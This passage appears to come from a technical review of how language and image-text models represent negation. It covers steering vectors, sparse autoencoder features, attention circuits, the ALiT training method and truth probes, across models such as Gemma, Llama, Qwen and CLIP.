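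To steer, they added the vector at every token of the source sentence, but not at the instruction or the model's translation. They multiplied it by 2, 4 or 6 to add negation and by −2, −4 or −6 to remove it. This changes the activations much more than a real "not" does, which shifts the activation at the negated word by one times the vector on average and doesn't affect the words before it. The multiple could also be too small or too large. At layer 4 of Gemma-3-4B, a multiple of 2 added negation to only 9% of English sentences, while 4 added it to 97% and 6 to 67%.

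A flip counted as successful if the output passed four automatic tests. A fixed rule for each language checked the negation marker, and a language-identification program had to classify the output as the target language with a confidence of at least 0.5. The output had to be 2 to 200 words long, with at least 30% of its tokens distinct. It also had to score at least 30 out of 100 for character sequences shared with the model's unsteered translation of the opposite sentence.

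Three human annotators judged 800 steered outputs from Gemma-3-4B and agreed with the tests 96.5% of the time. In 27 of the 28 disagreements, the tests had missed a flip, so they were if anything too strict, even though the last threshold sounds lenient.

### How often it worked

The table gives the percentage of sentences in which the vector added or removed negation, by source language. The models translated English into Vietnamese and the other three languages into English.

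| Model | English (add / remove) | Vietnamese | French | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 87 / 77 | 65 / 82 | 82 / 99 | 85 / 96 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 98 / 88 | 83 / 96 | 92 / 94 | 99 / 98 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 99 / 95 | 93 / 97 | 84 / 100 | 98 / 97 |
| Qwen3-4B | 91 / 93 | 78 / 96 | 60 / 98 | 97 / 96 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98 / 93 | 97 / 94 | 95 / 98 | 99 / 95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95 / 91 | 86 / 74 | 87 / 95 | 95 / 96 |

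Random vectors of the same length added negation to no sentences in the median of five tries, and removed it from at most 8%. Noise can apparently remove negation but not add it, so the addition rates in the table are more impressive than the removal rates.

Linear probes could detect negation over a wider range of layers than steering could change it. The probes reached perfect accuracy in the middle layers, whereas steering peaked in a narrower band and then declined. This decline may mean that the vector is a signal that later layers use. Alternatively, because the vector changes only the source sentence, adding it in the higher layers may be too late, since attention has already carried the negation to the place where the model writes its translation.

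### One vector for several languages

A vector from one language usually worked in the others. The English vector added negation in 48% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and source language, and removed it in 77% to 99%. Averaged over all pairs of different languages, each model's success rate was between about 80% and 95% for both adding and removing negation. The French vector transferred worst. It added negation to 45% to 81% of Vietnamese sentences, and in Llama it removed negation from only 43% of English ones.

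Nguyen and colleagues then applied the English vectors of three models, without adjustment, to Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian. The vectors added negation in at least 85% of cases and removed it in at least 88%. The English vectors were also almost identical whether the prompt asked for a Vietnamese, French or Chinese translation, with cosine similarities of about 0.99 or higher (1 means that two vectors point the same way, and 0 that they are perpendicular). This suggests that the vector represents negation in the source sentence rather than the particular word the model is about to write.

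Vectors from different source languages were less alike, with cosine similarities from 0.48 to 0.82. The average for each model was about 0.65, an angle of roughly 50 degrees. This is far from a coincidence, since similarities for random vectors stayed below 0.06 in absolute value, but the vectors still differ too much between languages to be called the same direction.

The similarities for the two larger Gemma models would have been much higher if they had included one very large entry of the vector. That entry was over 2,000 times the size of the median entry and accounted for 84% to 93% of the squared length. With it included, the average similarity was about 0.96. Setting it to zero reduced the average to 0.64 in one model and 0.67 in the other, but changed the flip rates by only about half a percentage point on average. A high cosine similarity between two operator vectors may therefore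 tell us little about the operator.

The method also worked on longer, more natural sentences from FLORES-200, a standard translation benchmark, such as "Schneider testified via videolink from a USAF base in his homeland". With the English vector, Gemma-3-4B added negation in 91% to 95% of cases and removed it in about 99%. Qwen3.5-9B was slightly worse at adding it, at 84% to 88%. Llama was much less reliable, with addition rates from 58% to 86%. Another language model judged these outputs and somewhat overcounted successful flips. In a check of 1,728 outputs from Gemma-3-4B, it accepted 106 flips that human annotators rejected and missed only 3.

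These sentences were easier than natural text in that the part to negate was unambiguous and marked in advance. Nguyen and colleagues started with 1,012 sentences and kept 216, removing those whose negation was ambiguous or hard to match across the four languages. They also excluded verbs like "think", because "I don't think it's open" usually means "I think it isn't open". A language model marked the main clause, and they added the vector only there.

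### A single feature can do the same job

The difference-in-means vector could be a mixture of many things that change when "not" appears. To look for something simpler, Nguyen and colleagues used published sparse autoencoders for three of the models. They ranked the features by how much more active they were in negated English sentences, found the layers where the top ten features together could steer the model, and then tested each of those features separately. Steering worked at only a few layers and with only a small fraction of the features, but every model had at least one feature that could control negation by itself. They scaled each feature's direction to match the length of the best difference-in-means steering vector at that layer.

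| Model and layer | Where the feature is active | Added negation | Removed negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 4 | on the negation words | 91–97% | 91–96% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, layer 10 | on the negation words and on later tokens | 93–99% | 94–98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 13 | mostly on other tokens in negated sentences | 72–90% | 57–92% |

The ranges cover the four source languages. Llama's lowest scores were for Vietnamese, where its feature was also less active. On the natural sentences, a single feature sometimes did better than the full vector. In Qwen3.5-9B, it added negation to 96% of the French sentences, compared with 88% for the full vector.

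The Gemma feature, the most revealing of the three, is essentially a detector for negation words in several languages, and it sits in an early layer. In the 150 negated English sentences used to build the vector, it was active 132 times on "not" and 18 times on "cannot". It was active 150 times each on Vietnamese "không" and French "pas". It also responded to some uses of Vietnamese "tôi" ("I"), equally often with and without a negation, and to Chinese 很 ("very"), which often occupies the position where 不 ("not") would go. Adding the feature's direction to an affirmative sentence makes the model produce a negative translation more than 90% of the time. The simplest explanation is that the remaining layers process the sentence as if it contained a real "not".

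### Does it work without the word "not"?

Subtracting the vector also seems to reverse negation expressed without "not". Models sometimes translated a negated Chinese sentence into English with a prefix or an antonym instead, as in "We are unwilling to participate". The automatic test excluded these cases because it relies on negation markers, but Nguyen and colleagues examined them by hand. Subtracting the vector reversed the meaning in 30 of 44 cases. For example, "unwilling to participate" became "want to participate", "unclear" became "clear", and "rarely" became "often".

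This result shows that the vector controls more than the English word "not", since the model had to choose between whole words like "rarely" and "often". It doesn't establish that the vector represents negative meaning in general, because the Chinese sentences all contained the ordinary negation marker 不. The Chinese for "unwilling" here is 不愿意, literally "not willing", and "rarely" is 不常, "not often". The vector acts on the source sentence, so it had a marker to remove. Showing that it covers negation without such a marker would require starting from a word like "unwilling" in an English source sentence. Nguyen and colleagues leave prefixes such as "un-" and verbs such as "fail" and "lack" to future work.

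### Why an earlier study found less sharing

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) had already looked for grammatical features that languages share, using 23 languages and two models, Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. They found that for some concepts, up to half of the most important features were the same across languages. But they mention negation as one of the few concepts for which the overlap differed between the two models, and Nguyen and colleagues describe Brinkmann and colleagues' result as weak sharing of negation features.

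The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. Brinkmann and colleagues trained a separate probe for each language and grammatical concept, using activations summed over all the tokens of a sentence. They estimated how strongly each sparse autoencoder feature influenced the probe, and compared the top 32 features between languages. Two languages that shared only one of those features would have an overlap of less than 2% (1 of 63 distinct features), but that one feature might be enough to add or remove negation in both.

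Their sentences also came from Universal Dependencies, a collection of grammatically annotated text, and were not matched pairs. A probe trained on such sentences can use anything that often accompanies negation in a given language, and summing over a long sentence can dilute a signal that is strongest on one word. The choice of layer may also matter. Brinkmann and colleagues used only layer 16, whereas Nguyen and colleagues found effective negation features only at layers 4 and 13 of Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of one of the models Brinkmann and colleagues used.

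Brinkmann and colleagues tested tense, gender and number in their translation experiments but never steered negation. They also observed that some features with a large effect on a probe had little effect on the model's own output. A low overlap between features that influence probes therefore doesn't show whether the features that control output are shared.

Features can also recur across settings without reliably improving performance, so counting shared features is a poor substitute for testing their effects. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026), by some of the same researchers as the negation study, looked for features involved in translation generally in Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. Across four combinations of prompt and languages, 22 features recurred in each model, but only one in each improved translation across most of 23 language configurations.

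### Carrying negation over without reasoning from it

The translation results are strong evidence that negation can be read and steered in these models. They provide hardly any evidence that negation is a shift, because a model can translate "The door is not open" using only a flag for the polarity q, without working out that the door is shut.

Nguyen and colleagues added the vector to affirmative sentences and subtracted it from negated ones, but they did not add it to sentences that were already negated. That test would help to show whether the vector acts as an operator or a flag. If it applies "not" as an operator, adding it to "The door is not open" should produce a double negation, which the model might translate as "The door is open". If it only sets a flag, the translation should stay negative, because the flag is already set.

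Answering a negated question depends more on how the negation affects the rest of the sentence. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) builds a similar average vector from original and negated benchmark prompts, then tests whether subtracting it from a negated prompt moves the outputs of later attention and MLP blocks back towards their values for the original prompt. This is a more direct test of how the rest of the model uses the vector.

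### A negation direction that the scoring ignores

Models that match images with text show what can happen when no later layers can act on such a vector. The best known, CLIP, has one network for images and another for text. Each turns its input into a vector of length one, called an embedding, and the dot product of the two embeddings measures how well the image and text match. People use CLIP to search for images, where "a kitchen with no fridge" is an ordinary request.

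CLIP handles queries containing "no" badly. In *Similarity Is Not Logic*, Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that it ranked photographs almost the same way for queries like "a cat" and "no cat", with a correlation of 0.94 between the two rankings. When they paired a photograph containing the object with one that didn't, the one without it scored higher for the "no" query only 11.2% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. Five versions of CLIP with further training, most of it aimed at negation, scored between 9.3% and 19.0%.

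The text network does encode the negation. Alshehri and colleagues subtracted the embedding of each object's name from the embedding of "not" plus the name. The differences were 31% as long as the embeddings, and their average cosine similarity across objects was 0.62, about as high as between Nguyen and colleagues' vectors for different languages. By that standard, CLIP has a negation direction. But the differences are small enough that the object's name dominates the comparison. A plot of CLIP's text features in *Not Just What's There* (2026) also shows "there is a woman" close to "there is not a woman", with sentences about other things further away.

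Making the direction longer would not solve the problem. Let f be the embedding of an image and g(cat) that of the text "cat", and suppose that "no" added the same vector d to every text embedding. The score for "no cat" would then be

$$f\cdot\big(g(\text{cat})+d\big) = f\cdot g(\text{cat}) + f\cdot d$$

(Rescaling the text embedding to length one divides all the scores for a query by the same number, so it doesn't change the ranking.) The first term is still higher for pictures of cats. Whatever d is, the second term is the same for "no cat" and "no dog", so it cannot penalise only cats in one search and only dogs in the other.

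A further test by Alshehri and colleagues fits this argument. They removed from each negated embedding the part that points towards the object itself. Scoring images with only the remainder ranked them correctly 65% of the time on average. Accuracy fell to 51% when they swapped remainders between objects, for example using the one for dogs to search for images without cats. The remainders were similar to each other, with an average cosine of 0.65, but the useful information was in the parts that differed.

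They also tried increasing the weight of this remainder in the original query. For a single negated object, accuracy rose from 12% to about 66%. For "neither A nor B" it stayed far below chance, because the remainder gave higher scores to images that contained both objects. A much better method was to score the image for "cat", convert the score to a probability p and use 1 − p for "no cat", which raised accuracy from 11.2% to 88.7%. This is the same operation that turns a truth value t into 1 − t, but it is performed outside the network.

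Steering inside the text network is more promising, because later layers can still combine the negation with the object. Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026), in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, trained linear probes on 4,000 captions and negated versions of them. In three CLIP models, the probes distinguished the two with at least 99% accuracy at layer 4. Sammani and colleagues then used the probe's weights as a direction u of length one, and for queries with a negation they replaced the activation h at the last token of every layer with

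$$(1-\alpha)\,h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,u$$

which moves h towards u while roughly preserving its length. A strength of α = 0.13 worked best, and larger values made the results worse.

The test used 900 short queries, such as one for a supermarket scene with a shopping cart but no cashier, and a collection of 25,000 images. A separate model judged whether each retrieved image fitted the description and left out the unwanted object. Steering raised the share of searches with a correct top result from 44.9% to 54.3%, and the share with at least one correct result in the top five from 84.7% to 98.0%. A version of CLIP fine-tuned on 12 million examples of negation got the top result right 53.1% of the time. When two smaller models judged the results, the fine-tuned CLIP did slightly better than steering, so the two methods are about equally good by this measure.

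On a set of unusual images, such as a giraffe indoors, the number of queries with a correct top result rose from six to eight, out of only ten. Sammani and colleagues also don't report a comparison with random vectors of the same length. Their main test is easier than the one Alshehri and colleagues used, because many pictures of shopping carts contain no cashier, so a model can return a correct picture without using the word "no". It would be informative to run the steered model on the harder test, where a picture without a cat has to score higher than a picture with one.

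## How models combine "not" with the thing negated

Unlike translation, completing "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" requires a model to combine "not" with "amphibian". To decide between two hypotheses about how this happens, Zhou and colleagues traced the process in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

Under suppression, the model activates animals in general and lowers the scores of amphibians. Under construction, it builds a representation of "not an amphibian", which then favours words like "dog" much as any other concept favours related words. Earlier interpretability work had mostly found suppression, by attention heads that lower the score of whatever word they attend to. Neither mechanism would be a shift, because the model has to add something different to the residual stream for "not an amphibian" than for "not a mammal".

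### Following one prompt

Zhou and colleagues used 648 pairs of prompts, made by phrasing 162 questions in four ways. In the amphibian pair, the affirmative prompt has "indeed" where the negated one has "not", so the two are equally long. Each prompt has one designated answer, in this case "frog" for the affirmative and "dog" for the negated.

First, attention in the early layers copies information about "not" to the last token of "amphibian". To detect this information, Zhou and colleagues reduced the activations at that token to the two dimensions along which they vary most, fitted a linear classifier to nine-tenths of the pairs and tested it on the rest. By layer 4, the classifier separated negated from affirmative prompts almost perfectly. In a plot of layer 11 in Llama, most of the arrows drawn from affirmative activations to their negated partners point in roughly the same direction.

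Zhou and colleagues consider it plausible that "not an amphibian" may be little more than "amphibian" plus a fixed vector for "not" at this stage. If so, the activation contains both the concept and the negation, but the model still has to combine them.

To find out where that happens, they disabled the attention heads at the last token of the prompt, a few layers at a time, by letting them attend only to that token and the first token, which carries no useful information. This is a fairly gentle intervention, because those two tokens already received 64% to 80% of the attention in the six models they examined. In Llama, accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply when they disabled the heads around layer 14 (of 32). Replacing the heads' outputs with those from the affirmative prompt pointed to the same part of the model.

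They then applied the logit lens to what these heads write at the last token. When the prompt contained "not gas", the top tokens included "solid". "Not in Asia" gave "America", and "not located near the ocean" gave "inland". If these tokens reflect what the model represents, it has by this point converted the negated phrase into a positive concept.

In the last step, MLP blocks in roughly layers 17 to 25 promote answers that fit the concept. Zhou and colleagues broke these blocks' outputs into sparse autoencoder features and looked for those that favoured the right answer more in the negated prompt than in the affirmative one. When the prompt asked for operating systems that are not open source, a feature at layer 21 promoted "Windows" and ".exe". When it asked for things that are not gases at room temperature, a feature at layer 22 promoted "metal" and "silver". Both look like features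 for ordinary things rather than for negation. But the evidence for this step is thin. They inspected 50 features by hand for each of about 20 prompts, and found interpretable ones for only 8 of the prompts.

### How much construction, how much suppression

To see how common this was, Zhou and colleagues used another language model to check the ten tokens that attention promoted most at each layer from 10 to 18. It identified at least one token related to "not Y" in more than 80% of the examples. Among the tokens that attention suppressed most, it identified at least one related to "Y" in more than 30%. Both counts peaked at layer 14. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models both construct a representation of "not Y" and suppress "Y", and that construction matters more.

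The 80% is weaker evidence than it sounds, because one suitable token out of 90 was enough, and the instructions to the judging model accepted "Remaining" as evidence of "not biodegradable". The paper also doesn't report how often such tokens turn up for affirmative prompts, which shouldn't produce a negated concept. The 30% could be too low, since the tokens at the bottom of a logit-lens list are often meaningless even when those at the top make sense, as Zhou and colleagues found with their own sparse autoencoder features. The ordering is probably right for these prompts, but I wouldn't read much into the ratio.

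Negating a concept may suppress it but doesn't erase it. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) compares activations when a prompt mentions a concept, tells the model to suppress it, or leaves it out. The concept was easiest to read from the activations when the prompt simply mentioned it, but it was far easier to read when the model was told to suppress it than when the prompt left it out. In *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025), Mann, Saxena and colleagues found that early layers suppress a forbidden word while a few attention heads in the middle layers amplify it.

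### Sensitive to "not" and still wrong

The models in this study often complete the prompts wrongly, with sentences like "An animal that cannot fly is a bird". Zhou and colleagues therefore measured both accuracy, which is whether the right answer gets a higher logit than the wrong one, and sensitivity, which is only whether "not" moves the gap between the two logits in the right direction. Suppose the logit for "frog" is 6 higher than the logit for "dog" after "indeed" but only 1 higher after "not". The model is sensitive to the negation but still gives the wrong answer, "frog".

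| Model | Accuracy, affirmative | Accuracy, negated | Sensitivity | Accuracy, negated, late attention disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

Sensitivity is a weak test because it counts a tiny change as much as a large one, but it does show that the negation has some effect on the models. Averaging over several acceptable answers per prompt raised accuracy on negated prompts only slightly, to between 53% and 64%.

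Zhou and colleagues argue that accuracy near 50% reflects a systematic lean towards the affirmative answer rather than guessing. The last column of the table shows their evidence. When they disabled all attention from some layer onwards, accuracy on negated prompts rose in every model. The best starting layer was always past the midpoint. In Llama it was layer 17, only a little after the heads that process the negation. Accuracy on affirmative prompts had nearly reached its final level by then. So some later heads seem to promote "frog" whether or not the prompt contains "not", because "amphibian" often occurs near "frog".

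These gains are somewhat optimistic because Zhou and colleagues chose the best layer using the same prompts on which they report accuracy. Even then, about a third of the answers stayed wrong, so the late heads can't be the only cause. Checkpoints from OLMo 2's training suggest where the shortcut comes from. Accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply early in training, then recovered and levelled off, although the model was sensitive to negation from an early stage.

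### Negating a fact

In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues studied questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?". They used six benchmarks, covering facts, pictures and reasoning about fictional worlds, to build 105,048 pairs of questions. Each pair contained a question and a version negated with "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". They then looked at the questions a model had answered correctly without the negation.

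The eight models repeated their answer in 37% to 71% of these cases. Gemma 3-27B did best and Llama 3.1-8B did worst. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its answer in 40% of cases and GPT-5.6 Luna in 52%. When a model changed its answer, the new one was of the right kind, such as another city, 87% to 98% of the time.

Some of the repetition may be a reasonable response to odd questions. People rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain, so a model might treat the "not" as a mistake. The questions with "never" are even odder, and three human checkers all agreed on whether the negation covered the whole question in only 71% of those they saw.

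To trace the negation through the 48 layers of Gemma 3-12B, Yoon and colleagues replaced the part of an attention output that came from one group of words with the corresponding part from the paired prompt. They then measured how far this moved the model's preference between its original and its new answer. "Not" first affected the words that specify the kind of answer ("the capital of"), in layers 8 to 11. Those words and others then affected the last token in layers 22 to 25. The direct route from "not" to the last token produced a shift of only 1.3%, compared with about 22% for the route from "the capital of".

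*How Language Models Compute Negation*, a 2026 workshop study of factual prompts in Gemma 3 and Qwen3, describes the same order of events. The model first merges the negation with the relation and later attends less to the subject ("Spain"). The study finds no late switch that simply flips the answer at the last position.

The evidence from smaller models is much weaker. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) compared 12,000 pairs of affirmative and negated sentences in GPT-2 Small and traced the strongest effects to attention heads in layers 4 to 6 of 12. The paper's score is the log-probability of a target word in the affirmative context minus its log-probability in the negated one, and a positive score counts as a failure. But adding "not" to a sentence about Paris being the capital of France should make "France" less likely, which makes the score positive.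 The 100% failure rate for capitals may therefore mean that GPT-2 responded to "not" every time.

The study's test of whether the heads are sufficient has a similar problem, because it inserts activations from the affirmative sentence, which would weaken the effect of "not" in any case. On an outside set of 360 sentence pairs, disabling the heads changed the average score only from 0.762 to 0.755. The results show that these heads influence the target word in the study's own templates, but not that they carry out negation.

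Tariq, Cong and colleagues, in *Decoding Logical Negation in Large Language Models*, found that GPT-2 Small performed close to chance on artificial logic tasks. They then tested Gemma-2-27B with invented words, so that the model couldn't rely on facts learned in training. A few sparse autoencoder features at layer 10 responded to "no", "never", "fail" and "un-", and changing these features reversed the model's logical conclusion. This extends steering to a task where the model has to use the negation, and to forms of negation other than "not". The result doesn't show whether the features perform the reversal or trigger it in later layers.

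### The same change for every question

Yoon and colleagues tested something close to the claim that "not" is a shift. They compared pairs of questions with and without "not" and took the difference in activation at the last token, using only pairs where the model gave a suitable new answer to the negated question. At layer 22 of Gemma 3-12B, these differences had an average cosine similarity of 0.853 with their mean, even though the questions had different answers.

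A cosine of 0.853 means that about 73% of a difference's squared length (0.853²) lies along the shared direction. The remaining 27% or so varies with the question. The 0.853 may be inflated, because a single huge entry raised the similarities between Nguyen and colleagues' negation vectors in the same model, and Yoon and colleagues don't report a figure that leaves out such entries.

The causal test, which doesn't depend on the cosine, subtracted the mean difference at the last token of a negated prompt and let the model continue. At the best layer, around 25, the model returned to the original answer in 48.6% of cases. At layer 24 it did so in 41.8%, compared with 4.6% without the intervention, and the gap between the two answers moved about a quarter of the way back.

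The result was weaker in other models. At the layers chosen for this comparison, the original answer returned in 40.1% of cases in Gemma 3-4B (up from 13.8%) and 11.6% in Qwen3.5-9B (up from 1.1%). The rate stayed at about 20% in Llama 3.1-8B, but layer 24 was a poor choice for that model. In a later test on factual questions, removing the vector at layer 14 in Llama moved the answer gap 21% of the way back.

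The original answer could fail to return for two reasons. The part of the change that varies with the question may matter, or later attention may fetch the negation again from "the capital of", where the intervention left it untouched. The 48.6% therefore can't tell us how much of the negation is a shift. What the vector does next is more informative, and Yoon and colleagues found three effects in the later layers:

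- Some heads stop looking up the original answer. One head in layer 31 gave 36.3% of its attention to words like "Spain" in the original question and 8.6% in the negated one.
- Other heads attend more to "the capital of", which keeps the model looking for a city.
- Some MLP neurons favour particular replacements, such as "Paris".

Resetting five of the heads to their values from the original question moved the answer gap 21.4% of the way back, and resetting 256 neurons moved it 24.7%. Resetting random heads and neurons moved it 2.1% and 0.1%, respectively. But the lookup head from layer 31 contributed little by itself, as restoring what it took from the answer words moved the gap by only 0.8%.

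The labels for these effects also oversimplify them. When Yoon and colleagues doubled the changes in the neurons that supposedly promote a replacement, the replacement's log-probability fell by 1.1 and the original answer's fell by 8.3, so the neurons worked mainly by suppressing the original answer.

A further experiment comes close to the test for a cue described with the toy door model. Yoon and colleagues removed the negation vector from layer 24 of Gemma 3-12B, this time at every generated token as well, and the original answer returned in 56.6% of 612 factual cases. When they removed the vector but held the selected heads and neurons at their values under negation, the rate fell to 17.4%. Holding random components in place made almost no difference. Most of the vector's effect on the answer therefore passes through later components, as one would expect of a flag that controls them.

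### Why confident answers resist "not"

The more confident a model was in its original answer, the more often it repeated that answer under negation. This would happen if "not" subtracted a roughly fixed amount c from the answer's lead m. The lead under negation would then be m − c, so the answer would change only if m were smaller than c. If "not" instead multiplied the lead by −1, even confident answers would change, because a large lead would become an equally large deficit.

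Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, found the same pattern with a different kind of negation, the instruction not to use a certain word. Qwen2.5-7B broke the instruction in 5% of samples when the forbidden word was an unlikely answer without the instruction (a probability below 0.2), and in 44% when it was a very likely one (0.8 or more). Among the likely words, the instruction lowered the probability by an average of 0.90 where it succeeded and 0.19 where it failed. Part of that difference is expected, because a word that the model still produces must have kept a high probability.

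The failures arose in layers 22 to 27 of 28. Compared with successes, MLP blocks pushed harder towards the forbidden word and attention pushed against it less. How much the model attended to the forbidden word made no difference.

When the model failed in Yoon and colleagues' tests, the negation mechanism was active but weaker than in successful cases. The layer 31 lookup head's attention to the answer words fell from 38.1% to 17.2%, compared with 8.6% when the model succeeded. Strengthening the mechanism by doubling the 256 neurons' changes and removing what five heads took from the answer words led the model to abandon its repeated answer in 42% of failures.

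It is still unclear why confidence matters. In the heads they had identified, Yoon and colleagues found no sign that the model looks up the original answer more strongly in the cases that fail, which would be the obvious explanation. The difference was too small to distinguish from zero in three of the four models, and it was reversed in Gemma 3-4B.

A second cause of failure, that models have favourite replies to negated questions, is easier to connect with shifts. To see how these favourites arise, Yoon and colleagues searched for a small set of dimensions that represents which answer the model prefers within a category. Swapping the coordinates in those dimensions between a question about Spain and one about France should move the preference from "Madrid" towards "Paris". Adding "not" to questions moved activations within these dimensions towards the model's favourite reply, in a similar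 direction whatever the original answer was.

This part of the process resembles a shift, and it fails where a shift would be expected to fail. If the favourite answer is "Paris", moving towards it gives a good answer for Spain but a wrong one for France. In 42 of 44 comparisons across models and benchmarks, the answer changed less often when the original answer was also the favourite.

### Training a model to reverse its lead

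Yoon and colleagues used the confidence result to design a training method, Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT). It starts from the change that "not" already makes to a model's logits and exaggerates it:

$$\text{target} = \text{logits}_{\text{original}} + \beta\,\big(\text{logits}_{\text{negated}} - \text{logits}_{\text{original}}\big)$$

The multiplier β is at least 1 and differs from question to question. Suppose "Madrid" has a logit of 10 and "Paris" 6 in the original question, a lead of 4. With "not" they become 8 and 7, so "Madrid" still wins. The method picks the smallest β that puts another answer ahead by the original lead of 4. Here β is 8/3, which gives about 4.7 for "Madrid" and 8.7 for "Paris". A lead of 4 has become a deficit of 4, just as if the training target had multiplied it by −1. (If "not" already produces a large enough deficit, β stays at 1, and there is an upper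 limit of 20.)

They trained Gemma 3-12B on one factual benchmark, PopQA, and tested it on new PopQA questions and on the five other benchmarks. All the methods in the table also penalised changes to answers without negation. Diversity is 100% minus the share of the most common answer. In each cell, the PopQA figure comes first.

| Method | Changed the answer | Right kind of answer | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
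| No extra training | 58% / 47% | 100% / 97% | 91% / 80% |
| ALiT | 97% / 85% | 100% / 98% | 87% / 76% |
| Training on a replacement answer | 97% / 87% | 100% / 99% | 8% / 39% |
| Lowering the original answer's probability | 100% / 89% | 54% / 58% | 75% / 84% |
| Preferring a replacement to the original | 100% / 99% | 43% / 53% | 74% / 84% |

ALiT is the only method that did well on all three measures, and it lowered the model's average on four general tests only slightly, from 78.0% to 77.7%. Training on a replacement answer mostly taught the model to give the same few replies. When the original answer was already the model's most common reply, this training lowered the rate of changed answers from 34.2% to 18.8%.

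ALiT raised that rate to 40.2%, so most of these hard cases remained unsolved. Yoon and colleagues report 67.1% for the other questions. Both figures are well below the overall rates of 97% and 85%. The paper doesn't explain this discrepancy, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

### Whether the two accounts conflict

Zhou and colleagues treat construction as the main mechanism, while Yoon and colleagues emphasise suppression and favourite replies. Much of the difference comes from the prompts. "Not a gas" narrows the options to solids and liquids, which gives the model a concept to build. "Not the capital of Spain" describes every city except one and matches no particular concept, so the model can do little more than stay within the category of cities and avoid "Madrid".

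The two papers also mean different things by suppression. Zhou and colleagues looked for heads that lower a word's score. A head that only stops retrieving "Madrid" doesn't lower any word's score, so its effect would not show up among the most demoted tokens. Their count of 30% could have missed the kind of suppression Yoon and colleagues describe.

The two papers may be describing some of the same heads when they explain why models fail. Zhou and colleagues blame separate shortcut heads in the later layers, whereas Yoon and colleagues blame a negation mechanism that is too weak. A late head that still gives 17% of its attention to "Spain" after a "not" fits either explanation. Disabling late attention on Yoon and colleagues' questions, as Zhou and colleagues did on theirs, would help show whether the heads are the same.

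The two groups disagree about whether the replacement depends on the excluded word. In Zhou and colleagues' account it does, since "not gas" leads to "solid". Yoon and colleagues found that the replacement depends mainly on the category, in which case the model might promote "solid" by default for any state of matter. One could test this by asking for something that is not a solid and checking whether the middle layers still promote "solid".

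## Negation, "and", "or" and the representation of truth

Negated statements are easier to score than negated questions, because "Paris is not in Spain" is true, while "What is not the capital of Spain?" has many acceptable answers. Researchers also have a practical reason to study them, because a probe that could detect a statement's truth from a model's activations might reveal when the model is lying. Early probes did well on sentences like "Paris is in France", but Levinstein and Herrmann found that some of them failed on sentences containing "not", as Marks and Tegmark (2023) recount in *The Geometry of Truth*.

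### Why the probes failed

Four sentences about Paris cover every combination of base truth b and polarity q. The truth of the whole sentence is t = b × q.

| Sentence | b | q | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Spain | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Spain | −1 | −1 | +1 |

In affirmative sentences, b and t are always equal, so a probe trained only on these sentences could learn either one. In negated sentences they are always opposite, so a probe that has learned base truth, b, will get every negated sentence wrong.

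The usual measure of a truth probe is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen true sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that ranks every false sentence above every true one gets 0. Vicidomini (2026, *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*) fitted a direction to affirmative sentences in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The direction had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative sentences and 0.079 on negated ones.

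An AUROC of 0.079 is as informative as one of 0.921. Guessing would not produce a score this low, so the activations must represent whether the underlying fact is true, but the direction doesn't reflect the effect of "not".

A more flexible probe doesn't solve the problem. Levinstein and Herrmann found that even small neural networks, which can learn nonlinear patterns, failed on "not". Training on affirmative sentences doesn't favor t over b for any type of probe.

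### Three directions with confusing names

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure with two directions instead of one. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, give the formula, which in terms of t and q is

$$h \approx \mu + t\,v_G + tq\,v_P$$

Here μ is the average activation for a set of sentences, $v_G$ is the "general" truth direction and $v_P$ is the "polarity-sensitive" truth direction. Since t = b × q and q² = 1, the product tq is just b. The second direction therefore tracks base truth, and despite its name it doesn't separate negated sentences from affirmative ones. That difference is in μ, which has a separate value for each set of affirmative or negated sentences. Writing it out gives

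$$h \approx \mu_0 + t\,v_t + b\,v_b + q\,v_q$$

with one direction each for truth, base truth and polarity.

| Direction | Sentences on one side | Sentences on the other side | Names in the literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Paris is in France; Paris is not in Spain | Paris is in Spain; Paris is not in France | general truth direction |
| Base truth | Paris is in France; Paris is not in France | Paris is in Spain; Paris is not in Spain | polarity-sensitive truth direction, sometimes "polarity direction" |
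| Polarity | Paris is in France; Paris is in Spain | Paris is not in France; Paris is not in Spain | polarity direction, negation direction |

The vectors that Nguyen and colleagues used to add "not" to translations belong in the last row. Vicidomini's "polarity direction" belongs in the middle row. It is the difference between true and false affirmative sentences minus the same difference for negated sentences. For the Paris sentences, that is

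$$(\text{France}-\text{Spain})-(\text{not Spain}-\text{not France}) = (\text{France}+\text{not France})-(\text{Spain}+\text{not Spain})$$

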